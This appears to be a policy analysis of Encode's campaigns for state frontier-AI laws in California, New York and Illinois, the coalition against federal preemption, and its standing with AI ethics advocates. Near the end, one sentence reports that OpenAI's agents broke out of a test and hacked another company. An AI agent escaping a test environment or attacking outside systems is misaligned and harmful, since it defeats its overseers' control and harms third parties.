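SB 53 required no audits when Wiener introduced it, although Revanur told 80,000 Hours that they were originally central to the bill and that the sponsors had to negotiate them away. Audits had been central to SB 1047. Bauer-Kahan's committee added them to SB 53 in July, and they were gone by September 5, less than two months later. Dropping them went against the governor's experts, who had stressed independent evaluation. Another change made the bill stricter. The law defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people,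 down from 100 in the early July text, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Revanur said Encode was very excited that the final bill still covered models used internally. Companies often use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, and they never release some of them. She said industry negotiators wanted to remove coverage of internal use from the bill, and that it stayed in mainly because Encode fought hard for it.

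The September analysis supports part of this account. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still objected to the reports on internal use in their last letter, so industry did resist the provision. But nobody outside Encode has said who saved it, and it survived in a weaker form. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and reports in writing. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so Encode can't read them or tell whether a company took the task seriously.

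The legislature passed SB 53 in September with votes from both parties, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### CalCompute and economic justice

Economic Security California Action wanted both safety rules and wider access to computing power. It argues for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, by pointing to a shortage of computing power. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a report that Meta was trying to acquire 350,000 of the specialized chips that AI models need, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68. University researchers who need more chips often have to partner with the companies they might want to study. CalCompute would give them another choice, and startups could use it too.

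When Newsom signed SB 53, Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, praised its "public option for computing power" in the group's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025). The law starts more modestly. It sets up a 14-member consortium to write a plan for the public computing cluster, CalCompute, by January 1, 2027, and only if the legislature provides the money. Building the cluster would take another decision and probably much more money.

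Pairing the safety duties with CalCompute, a state plan for shared computers, still helped the campaign. CalCompute gave universities and small companies something to gain from a bill that otherwise imposed duties, and the University of California registered its support. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the head of the Omidyar Network, which also funds work on AI ethics, said that SB 53 "democratizes AI". Encode and the Secure AI Project had to give up very little in exchange, because CalCompute did not conflict with any of the safety duties.

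A catastrophic-risk advocate could object that cheap computing power helps more people train dangerous models. This worry seems minor given how much computing power California is likely to afford, and safety researchers need the chips too.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher bill than California's SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes, and the maximum fine for a first violation is now $1 million, the same as in California. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the state had opened registration for large developers before the law takes effect.

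Most of the evidence for Encode's part in New York comes from Encode. Revanur gives much of the credit to Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, who wrote the bill, and says Encode's work in California made its job in New York easier. Sunny Gandhi's staff biography lists the RAISE Act among the bills he has worked on. Neither source identifies a provision that Encode wrote or saved. New York also lacks California's system of outside sponsors, so no committee analysis lists Encode as one.

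Illinois went further than either state. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Gandhi called it "the strongest AI safety law in the country" in NBC 5 Chicago's *New Illinois law aims to prevent AI catastrophes before they happen*. The station reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, but it did not report what Encode had done to help pass it.

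| As of December 2026 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

The 80,000 Hours interviewer asked Revanur whether a weak law in California might set a low standard for everyone else. She cited the audits in Illinois as proof that standards can keep rising, and argued that legislators feel safer going further once another governor has signed a similar law. The fines give the interviewer's concern some support. New York's legislature passed a bill with a maximum fine of $10 million, but after California settled on $1 million, the final laws in New York and Illinois used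 the same figure. Other pressures on Hochul could explain New York's lower maximum, but opponents of a large fine could by then cite California.

### Whether the sponsors made a difference

Skeptics can argue that SB 53 would have passed without Encode. Attitudes toward AI had changed by 2025, after companies released much more capable reasoning models, and the governor's experts had recommended most of what the bill required. It was also fairly easy for companies to accept. Anthropic wrote in its letter of support that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. Governor Gavin Newsom's office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) praises the experts and quotes Wiener, but doesn't mention the sponsors. (Governors seldom thank lobbyists, so this last point doesn't mean much.)

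Revanur accepted much of this. She said the win had not been "against-all-odds", and that the experts' recommendations became the core of the bill. But she argued that Newsom would not have turned to the experts without SB 1047. That bill attracted so much attention that he said it had "created its own weather system", and he enlisted the experts when he vetoed it. Encode and its partners had also spent a year building a working relationship with Wiener's office and getting legislators used to the idea of regulating frontier models.

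The link between the vetoed bill and the experts is well documented and is the strongest part of her case, but it supports a claim about SB 1047 more than one about Encode. Wiener chose the subject before he approached any of the sponsors, and the bill's opponents helped make it famous.

Revanur also thinks that the allies Encode recruited in 2024 made the second campaign easier. The lists of supporters partly bear this out. The state labor federation, SEIU and the Iron Workers backed both bills, as did the parents' group ParentsTogether. SAG-AFTRA, the best-known recruit of 2024, was not among the more than 50 supporters of SB 53 in September 2025, perhaps because a much quieter bill didn't need movie stars. (Encode appeared on the list three times, under three versions of its name.)

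She was less sure that the first bill, SB 1047, should have been so ambitious. She said that advocates can make things worse by being too aggressive too soon, and that the bill may have had some of that effect. Even the word "liability" had provoked opposition, though the bill did not make developers liable for every harm their models caused. Wiener's office stressed that SB 53 created no new liability. The sponsors may therefore have learned from the first bill's defeat.

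The same legislators might have passed a transparency law in 2025 without any of these groups, but its details would probably have been different. Negotiators for large companies were trying to remove the reports on internal models, and someone with technical knowledge had to explain to Wiener's staff why the reports mattered. Encode was well placed to do this because Calvin had been working on the subject with Wiener since the first bill. Economic Security California Action probably had a similar effect on CalCompute, which was in both bills from the beginning and had few other advocates. Bauer-Kahan and her committee also deserve credit for the 2024 whistleblower protections and the 2025 audits, which people might otherwise attribute to the sponsors.

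Against the charge that the law is weak, Anthropic argued in its letter that without legal duties, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety programs to compete. A law that required only what they already did would at least stop them from doing so quietly. Revanur cared less about the safety plans than about giving state officials experience before a crisis. She also said that states often lack the experts and secure systems to handle sensitive information from AI companies, so Encode was now lobbying California and New York on staffing and enforcement. California's first public summary of incidents and whistleblower reports is due on January 1, 2027. Until then, outsiders have little evidence of whether companies report problems or whether anyone in the state government can act on them.

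### What the laws offer the AI ethics agenda

SB 53 does very little about bias, surveillance or harm to individual users. Under the law, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that unfairly rejected a million job applicants would not qualify, and neither would a chatbot that encouraged one teenager to kill himself. The whistleblower protections have the same limit, so an engineer who discovered either problem would have to rely on older laws.

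A few provisions are more useful to the ethics side, though none requires a company to treat anyone fairly. Frontier developers must publish each new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, which could help critics show that a company had ignored its own rules. If the legislature funds the CalCompute consortium, three of its 14 members will represent workers, and three more will come from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. Computing power from CalCompute would also help academics study bias in large models.

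SB 1047 offered slightly more on economic fairness. The June 2024 version would have required developers and large computing providers to publish uniform prices and barred them from discriminating unlawfully between customers. SB 53 contains nothing similar.

Supporters of SB 53 included groups that work mainly on present harms, such as Oakland Privacy, TechEquity Action and Mothers Against Media Addiction. They might have agreed with the safety duties, wanted CalCompute, or hoped for help with their own bills later. Encode and its partners got their most important law passed without the registered support of the ACLU, EFF or the AI Now Institute, which are among the best-known organizations in AI ethics. These three did not necessarily oppose the bill.

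Illinois legislators have served both agendas through separate laws. The state already had laws on AI in hiring, deepfake pornography and the copying of artists' voices when Pritzker signed SB 315. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who helped write the bill, told NBC 5 Chicago that she wanted to work on chatbots and children's mental health next. Separate bills are less elegant than the single license that Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023, but each bill needs only its own majority, and neither side has to give up part of its bill to save the other's.

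The September amendments to SB 53 reduce local campaigners' power by preventing California's cities and counties from making their own rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk from frontier models. Encode remained a sponsor after this change, although it had spent the early summer fighting a plan in Congress to block state AI laws.

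## Holding together the opposition to federal preemption

In May 2025, House Republicans added a provision to President Trump's main tax and spending bill that would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI. It would have stopped more than 1,000 bills then moving through state legislatures, according to Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025). Almost anyone who had won a state AI law, or hoped to win one, had a reason to oppose the provision.

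Groups can oppose a bill together for different reasons, without discussing what they would like instead, as long as they agree that it would leave each of them worse off. To pass a law, they have to agree on one text that each of them prefers to existing law. Sneha Revanur told 80,000 Hours that it is much easier to rally people with different goals "against a common enemy" than to get them to support the same thing.

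The table shows what five kinds of partner stood to lose, with one opponent of the moratorium from each.

| Partner | Example | State laws at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Parents of children harmed by chatbots or social media | ParentsSOS | Safety rules for chatbots and other online products that children use |
| Musicians and actors | Music Artists Coalition | Bans on cloning a voice or likeness, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act |
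| Family-policy conservatives | Institute for Family Studies | Bans on pornographic deepfakes, including those of children |
| Civil-rights groups | National Fair Housing Alliance | Rules against discrimination by software, such as Colorado's 2024 AI Act |
| Catastrophic-risk groups | Future of Life Institute | Safety duties for frontier developers, which no state had yet enacted |

Senate Democrats used this variety. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes the Teamsters on workers, the Institute for Family Studies on pornography, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thought ten years was far too long when AI might change the world in two. Encode's contribution covered deepfake pornography and scams against the elderly but not bioweapons or loss of control, although Encode was sponsoring SB 53 at the time. A group that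 had worked only on frontier models would have found it harder to argue convincingly about deepfakes and scams.

### The moratorium

The House passed the bill by a single vote. Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but is limited to taxing and spending, so they made the ban a condition of funding. Insurance Journal (2025) said the Senate version restricted only access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Opponents thought the condition was much broader. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* warned that a state that took any of the new money could lose its whole share of a $42.5 billion broadband program.

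In late June, the provision's main advocate, Ted Cruz of Texas, agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee on a compromise under which the ban would last five years. It would exempt laws on child safety and on artists' likenesses, unless they put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. On June 30, more than 130 organizations replied that a law written to deal with AI burdens AI by design, so the exemption might protect very little. Tennessee's own ELVIS Act, which protects artists' likenesses, might not have qualified.

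Blackburn then abandoned her own compromise. She said it did too little to protect "kids, creators and conservatives," as IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress* reported. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1 on July 1. Thom Tillis cast the only vote against it, and the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that Tillis was opposing every amendment on principle.

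Even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium. The vote count is a poor measure of senators' views, because those who had wanted the moratorium gained nothing by voting to keep it once it was sure to lose.

### The defense bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again in November to preempt state AI laws, using the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reported the attempt on November 19. Demand Progress' coalition letter of the same date, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), emphasized hiring, housing, healthcare and policing. Whistleblower groups argued in a December 2 letter, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), that preemption threatened state safeguards that insiders at AI companies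 had helped bring about.

The leaders dropped the provision in early December without a floor vote. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, they had persuaded Trump to hold back a draft executive order while they looked for a bill to attach the ban to. When they failed to find one, he signed the order on December 11.

Executive Order 14365 told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding and asked officials to draft a preemption bill for Congress. A president can do all of this, but can't repeal a state law by executive order. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC has made this point at every stage since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).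 ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months after the order, states were regulating AI more than before.

Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 act, the most ambitious state law against discrimination by AI, with a weaker one. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Legislators had other reasons to revise the act, which businesses had disliked from the beginning. Still, civil-rights groups lost much of their most important state law in the same months that Illinois was passing the strongest state law on frontier models, and a coalition that lobbies Congress could do little about it.

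### From a ban to a bargain

After the 99–1 vote, supporters of preemption had to offer something in exchange. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) describes a consensus that Congress should not preempt state laws without a national framework to replace them. On March 20, 2026, the White House published its framework, in which it asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and included protections for children.

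On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use. Large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating the bill's safety requirements. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would become "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) could not distinguish this from preemption in the draft's text. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the draft almost immediately, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*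 (2026).

The same two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could keep laws that protect minors, govern companies that use AI, or apply to businesses in general.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On November 19, Trahan published a revised outline that called for *floor preemption*, which would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal law does. On December 1, Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that her party could not wait until 2028.

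As of early December, no federal statute preempts state AI laws. Republicans control Congress until January, and *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that some Democrats feared Republicans would use those weeks to force through their own bill. The most likely candidate, a proposal by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, seemed far from a deal in October.

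### Who did the organizing

Encode says on its website that it "built and still run[s]" the coalition against preemption. Revanur describes the work more modestly, as a contribution alongside Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Adam Billen of Encode leads a monthly call that she says involves hundreds of allies. She thinks the call's main benefit is trust. A partner that objects to a line in a bill can phone someone at Encode to ask about it, she says, and is often persuaded because it believes Encode's staff are honest.

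Outsiders can't observe those calls, but they can read the joint letters:

- In June 2025, state lawmakers from all 50 states, led by a Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota, asked Congress to reject the moratorium. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, from the Transparency Coalition, lists five organizers: itself, Encode, ARI, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction.
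- Americans for Responsible Innovation publicized another letter from state lawmakers, with 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent from 43 states. It also ran a website, NoAILawBan.org, that tracked public opponents.
- Encode, ARI, Common Sense Media and the Young People's Alliance headed the letter of June 30. The other signatories included the NAACP, the Institute for Family Studies, the Music Artists Coalition, the American Federation of Teachers and Greenpeace.

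Most of the groups on the June 30 list work on child safety, sexual exploitation or consumer protection. Apart from the organizers, the Future of Life Institute is almost the only one known for work on catastrophic risk. The letter was about children and artists and did not mention the dangers that Encode's staff worry about most.

These letters are good evidence that Encode and ARI did much of the organizing, but not that Encode built the coalition by itself. Demand Progress had already gathered more than 140 organizations, including the Alphabet Workers Union, for a letter to House leaders in May 2025 (Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure*), and it organized again in November. At least two networks opposed preemption, and some groups belonged to both.

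### What else defeated the moratorium

Pressure on Republican senators probably mattered most in July 2025. Republicans held 53 seats, so even if every Democrat voted to remove the ban, a majority would still require four Republican votes.

Much of that pressure came from people who would have known about the issue without Encode. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other Republican governors wrote that they supported Trump's bill but could not accept losing the power to protect their citizens (Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*). Attorneys general from both parties also objected. These officials would have lost authority, and possibly broadband money, regardless of their views on AI. The House Freedom Caucus and the Heritage Foundation's advocacy arm also opposed the ban, as Obsolete reported.

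Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* gives much of the credit to conservatives. The activist Mike Davis told listeners of Steve Bannon's podcast to call their senators about an "AI amnesty", and texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. Davis later said that 3,000 people had contacted senators 9,000 times. Grace Chong, who works for Bannon's show and had as much reason as Encode to credit her own side, said the show had played a key role in changing Blackburn's mind.

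Thezvi, who worries mainly about AI catastrophe, concluded that the opposition had essentially nothing to do with that concern. He is probably right about people's motives, but groups that share his fears may still have played an important role. Encode recruits people who care about other issues and lets them speak. If that worked perfectly, parents and musicians would be the most prominent opponents in the public record, much as they are now.

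Encode's most plausible route to influence in July was through Blackburn. She represents Nashville, and Revanur names "singers in Nashville" among the partners. Testimony from Blackburn's staff about who persuaded her would resolve much of the uncertainty.

Encode and ARI may have mattered more in the later rounds. A defense bill needs Democratic votes, so a network that included unions and civil-rights groups had more to offer than it did in July. Matsui organized a letter from House members against the provision on November 26 (Matsui, 2025). In June 2026, ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan not to support a ban on state laws, and by November she was calling for a floor. The advertisements may not have caused this, because other House Democrats had also rejected her draft and her party had just won an election in which many candidates promised to regulate AI.

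### Whether child-safety rules could split the coalition

Leading the Future, a *super PAC* (a committee that can spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), wants one federal law to preempt state AI laws. It began in 2025 with more than $100 million, largely from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Its spending did not produce the Congress it wanted. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counted $27.9 million in midterm spending by pro-industry AI super PACs and $44.4 million by their pro-safety and populist rivals. By October, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) called preemption without an equal federal standard "untenable".

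The strategy of Build American AI, the PAC's advocacy arm, could damage the coalition more than attack ads. Its director, Nathan Leamer, said in April that child-safety protections were the only way to get child-safety advocates to accept preemption, and called them "smart politics". Mitchell (2026), in *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations*, also interviewed Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project, which had signed Encode and ARI's letter on sexual deepfakes in 2024. "We just have to make deals," Schweppe said. He wanted age checks for adult websites and app stores, more power for parents, and protection from chatbots, and said the White House framework would keep the support of groups like his if it included them.

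At least one former partner has stated conditions for accepting preemption, and they include nothing on frontier models or discrimination. Blackburn similarly said in 2025 that she wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law before it blocked state AI laws, which suggests that she might have accepted preemption afterward.

Child-safety groups also have reasons to refuse an exemption offered in return for leaving the coalition. The White House framework puts much of the responsibility for children on parents, while many of these groups want companies to have a legal duty of care. They may also doubt that an exemption would hold. Consumer Federation of America (2026) advised readers not to believe the promised exemptions, citing reports that the White House adviser David Sacks had called lawmakers in Utah and Florida to try to kill children's safety bills. The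 conditional exemption that Blackburn rejected is another reason for doubt. A group that left the coalition would have fewer allies if Congress or a court later narrowed its exemption.

Revanur says nobody has yet offered terms good enough to make a partner leave. Her claim that supporters of preemption have failed to form any coalition of their own is too strong, since Americans for Prosperity (2026) published a coalition letter in January asking for temporary preemption while Congress wrote a national framework. Her narrower complaint, that industry and the White House couldn't agree on what such a framework should contain, is easier to defend.

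The harder problem for Encode is that preemption bills have become narrower, and each new exemption removes somebody's reason to fight:

| Proposal | State laws it would block | Partners whose laws would mostly survive |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all AI laws, for ten years | None |
| Cruz and Blackburn's compromise, June 2025 | Nearly all AI laws, for five years, with conditional exemptions | Parents and artists, if the exemptions held up in court |
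| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Parents, artists, conservatives, and civil-rights groups in part |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers on transparency, audits and incident reports | All except catastrophic-risk groups |
| Trahan's floor, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | All |

The three areas covered by the FRONTIER Act are the main subjects of the laws Encode worked on in California, New York and Illinois. A parent who wants safer chatbots would lose little under it. The coalition might still stay together out of loyalty, or because its members expect a wider ban on state laws to follow, but members would then be defending laws that matter mainly to other groups. Civil-rights groups have one reason of their own to stay, which is that the bill might also stop a state from requiring bias audits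 of companies that make hiring software if courts read "developer" broadly.

Congress has also tested the loyalty of the catastrophic-risk groups. The June draft included federal safety duties and attention to loss of control, which these groups wanted, and they could have accepted it and left their partners to oppose it alone. Brad Carson of ARI instead called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed it, partly because states had done more on child safety and consumer protection. Both groups also wanted states to remain free to pass tougher frontier laws, so they were not acting only for their partners, but Steinhauser raised child safety when he could have left it out.

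### Agreeing on a federal law

Encode wants a federal law, but Revanur requires that it be stronger than anything the states have passed, including the audits in Illinois, and that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation have the money to do its work. These terms would satisfy a catastrophic-risk group but include nothing for musicians or for tenants rejected by a landlord's software. Those people would have to support the law as a favor, or at least agree not to oppose it.

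Adding something for every group would create new disputes. Family-policy conservatives want age checks, which privacy groups often oppose. Civil-rights groups want rules against biased software, but many Republicans dislike such rules. The new majority may also be divided. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect pressure for results to split a party that won with many different kinds of candidates.

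Trahan's floor avoids some of these quarrels by letting states keep stronger laws, but somebody has to decide which laws are stronger. Suppose a federal law requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours but doesn't cover models they use only internally. California allows 15 days, but it also requires regular summaries of the risks from internal models. A judge who compared the two laws as a whole might find California's weaker, and the state would lose the summaries that Encode fought for. If the judge instead compared them provision by provision, California would keep the summaries, but companies would have to follow both laws, which they want preemption to prevent.

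Any bill also has to get past Trump. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that the administration favors light regulation and can veto anything stricter. The day after the election, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) said Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

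The family-policy conservatives are the partners best placed to find those votes and the most openly willing to trade. A federal floor that states could exceed would probably keep them in the coalition, but give Trump little of the national uniformity he has asked for since 2025. If he offered to sign a strict children's safety law in exchange for blocking state rules on frontier developers, Schweppe's group could get most of what it wants, and Encode would have to ask it to turn the offer down.

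## Credibility with AI ethics advocates

Encode can ask a partner to turn down a good offer only if the partner trusts Encode. AI ethics advocates may struggle to trust Encode if they suspect it mainly cares about something else. A *credibility cost* is the trust, funding or cooperation that a group loses with one side because it also works with the other. For example, a civil-rights group might agree with everything Encode says about deepfakes but still keep its distance because of Encode's work on loss of control over AI.

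### Groups that fit no single category

Sociologists have a theory that this might happen because people often rely on specialists to judge an unfamiliar organization, and specialists tend to ignore whatever falls outside their subject. Zuckerman (1999), in *The Categorical Imperative*, tested the idea on American companies between 1985 and 1994. Stock analysts usually follow one industry and advise investors on what its companies are worth. If a company makes both jet engines and television programs, aerospace analysts and media analysts may each leave it to the other group. Investors then know less about the company and are less willing to buy its shares. Zuckerman found that companies traded at lower prices when the analysts who followed their industries did not cover them, a penalty he called the *illegitimacy discount*.

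Advocacy groups also depend on specialists for grants and press coverage, such as a foundation's program officer for racial justice or a reporter who covers AI safety. Each might pass over a group like Encode because it seems to belong to the other's field.

But the original evidence is weak. In *Revisiting Zuckerman's (1999) categorical imperative*, Goldfarb and Yan (2021) could not reproduce two of the original study's three sets of results, partly because that study contained a coding error. The results also failed to hold up under other plausible assumptions and in a later period.

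Research on protest movements is more encouraging. *Hybrid activism* (Heaney and Rojas, 2014) found no illegitimacy discount for hybrid organizations in the American antiwar movement after the September 11 attacks. These are organizations, such as a women's peace group, whose identity belongs to more than one movement. People who had been active in other causes were more likely than others to join them. The hybrids also had more central positions in the movement's network of contacts and brought significantly more people to demonstrations.

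The antiwar groups had an easier job than Encode, though. Many AI ethics advocates see work on catastrophic risk as something like a competitor for money and attention, whereas a feminist could join a women's peace group without seeing the antiwar movement that way. Turnout at demonstrations is also a poor measure for Encode, which has depended on the trust of a few dozen partners and legislators since it gave up on its volunteer network.

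The climate group Extinction Rebellion may be a closer parallel. Its American activists disagreed over whether to demand reparations and Indigenous sovereignty along with cuts in emissions, and some left to form a separate group. For *Transboundary-Spanning in Social Movements*, Gardner and Müller (2026) spent three months with the movement in the Northeast and interviewed 44 American activists. They found that the dispute over racial justice and disputes over how to run the organization affected each other. An outsider who saw only the split could easily have blamed it entirely on the dispute over racial justice. Outsiders could make a similar mistake if Encode lost an ally over, say, who got credit for a bill.

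### Silence about Encode

AI ethics advocates have written a lot of criticism of the catastrophic-risk side, but very little of it is about Encode. No prominent ethics advocate appears to have published a sustained criticism of the group. Complaints about efforts to bring the two sides together have mostly been about larger targets, such as the Future of Life Institute's alliance with Steve Bannon.

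This could mean that ethics advocates have no objection to Encode. It could also mean that they are hurting Encode by ignoring it, as analysts do to companies in Zuckerman's theory. Either way, a group that works on catastrophic risk has to deal with complaints about the whole field, because a potential partner who has read them will wonder whether they apply to that group.

### Money and priorities

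One complaint is that donors who fear catastrophe have too much say over what everyone else works on. Silva (2026), writing with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, argues in *Whose Safety?* that AI safety's money and political influence have shifted governments' attention from harms that already affect the public to existential risks. Their evidence includes 2025 publications from the governors of California and New York, probably about SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If so, their examples include two of Encode's main wins, although they are criticizing the AI safety field rather than Encode.

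Silva and Oduro looked for the same shift in research by using language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. They found that safety's share rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, overtaking ethics. Only 11 percent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers.

That is very fast growth, but their data show little sign that it came at the expense of ethics research. The two main ethics conferences published 138 papers in 2020 and 444 in 2025, slightly faster growth than at the ten conferences combined. Ethics researchers might have published more with some of the money that went to safety. Bo and colleagues point out that past grants, including OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the Alignment Project of Britain's AI Security Institute, mainly went to technical safety work. A researcher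 who wanted to interview people harmed by hiring software would have had trouble getting a grant from either program.

Loi and colleagues also object to the reasoning behind such grants. Longtermists may multiply a small chance of extinction by an enormous number of future people. If the future could hold 10 trillion people, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 10 million lives on average. By this measure, even a campaign certain to keep 1,000 people from being wrongly jailed is worth far less. Loi and colleagues don't object to caring about future generations, but they say that genuine dialogue is impossible while this method dominates, because it will nearly always override present harms.

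Many people who work on catastrophic risk don't rely on the 10 trillion figure. For someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will kill everyone, the expected number of deaths is 400 million, counting only people alive today. That person disagrees with AlgorithmWatch mainly about that probability. But a civil-rights group may not care which calculation a partner uses if both lead the partner to spend most of its effort on frontier models, as Encode does.

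### The language of safety

Another complaint is that talk of catastrophe helps the companies it is supposed to restrain. ACLU of New Jersey's *Artificial Intelligence Threatens Our Civil Rights* (2026) warns that when companies emphasize "the world-ending potential of their own products", people may lose sight of how AI already worsens inequality. Loi and colleagues add that companies might like the subject because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and irrelevant if nobody survives, and because they can look responsible by funding safety research in the meantime.

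The criticism that fear of catastrophe places no burden on AI companies applies better to speeches and voluntary promises than to laws. Large AI companies and investors fought SB 1047, and industry negotiators tried to remove the reports on internal models from SB 53. They would have had little reason to do so if these bills didn't burden them. However, the version of SB 53 that passed was mild enough for Anthropic to support, and a critic could say that it lets companies call themselves regulated while giving up very little.

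Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, writes that people in policy meetings he has attended prefer words like "safety" and "responsibility" because everyone can accept them. This creates what he calls a "temporary overlap" between people whose views are incompatible. They can agree that laws should stop a superhuman machine from controlling society, but anyone who asks how AI companies might control society seems to be bringing in politics. Salvaggio would like more discussion of cases like the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose dangers led to important changes in how manufacturers built cars.

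He also thinks AI is far too fragile to outsmart people. That claim has held up poorly, since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company nine months after the essay came out, but his point about vocabulary doesn't depend on it.

Encode's slogans are a good example of the language he dislikes. Hardly anyone could object to "pro-human pro-AI", and it names no opponent. Its campaigns fit his argument less well. In a 2024 interview on Encode's website, Revanur said that companies like Meta and OpenAI hold superficial private talks with civil society groups and then advertise their cooperation. A few months later Encode went to court over who should control OpenAI, which is a question about corporate power. It then took a much softer tone toward the company in public, so an ethics advocate could find evidence for either view of the group.

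### Race and the change of agenda

Encode is most open to the criticism that it has moved away from racial justice. It began with a campaign against biased risk scores and later dropped "Justice" from its name, and its current mission statement doesn't mention bias. No ethics advocate seems to have criticized Encode for this in print, but Silva and Oduro make a broader version of the criticism against the AI safety field. They argue that the field decides whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts only as "bias".

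Of the 2,182 safety papers identified, eight mentioned race. None made it the main subject, and none named Black communities. Among the 254 papers about race from either field, only three described racial harm as a safety problem.

Part of this result follows from how they sorted the papers. They put each paper into a single category and counted discrimination as an ethics topic. A paper mainly about discrimination was therefore an ethics paper, so it is unsurprising that none of the safety papers made race central. The figure of eight is more informative, because a paper on how people misuse chatbots could mention race in passing and still count as safety. Eight is probably an undercount of the papers that discuss race, since the models read only titles and abstracts.

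Silva and Oduro's evidence from company policies is more useful to campaigners. Frontier developers publish frameworks listing the dangerous abilities that would make them add safeguards to a model or stop. Most cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Few include a threshold for discrimination, so a company that promises to act if its model can help make a pathogen usually doesn't promise to act if the model treats Black applicants worse at scale. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a mandatory review by an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory results in ordinary use.

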